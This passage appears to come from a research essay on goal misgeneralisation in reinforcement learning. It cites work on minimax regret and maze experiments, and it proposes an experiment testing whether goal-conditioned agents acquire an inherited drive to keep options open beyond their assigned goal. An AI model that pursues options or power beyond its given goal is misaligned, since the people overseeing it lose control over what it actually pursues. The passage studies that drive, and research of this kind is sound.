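Regret can misdirect practice even when it is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that some regret may be impossible to remove. Once the policy has reached that limit, the procedure keeps selecting the situations where regret remains, and learning stagnates elsewhere even though the policy could still improve there.

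These experiments selected mazes rather than commanded goals, and measured whether the mouse pursued the cheese or a substitute. The results support the view that rare training cases can determine what a policy pursues, but the experiments did not test whether the policy keeps its options open.

### A test for an inherited drive

We found no experiment, including those above, that measured whether a goal-conditioned policy keeps more options open than its current goal requires.

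The building with two routes could be used to test whether an incentive to keep options open carries over after training. A researcher could train one group of agents with returns that stop at the first success and another with returns that include the next goal, using the same sampler for both. After training, each agent would receive a single goal that both A and B satisfy, with no goal after it. If the incentive carries over, the second group should still take the longer route to A when p was high in training, and should take B when p was below about 0.21. The first group should take B whatever the value of p in training.

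The researcher would also need to test the agent with B as the only goal. If it reaches B easily then, but takes the detour to A when either place would do, poor skill cannot explain its preference. If agents in the first group also favoured A, the likely cause would be a habit from practice, since their returns included no reward for keeping the next goal within reach.
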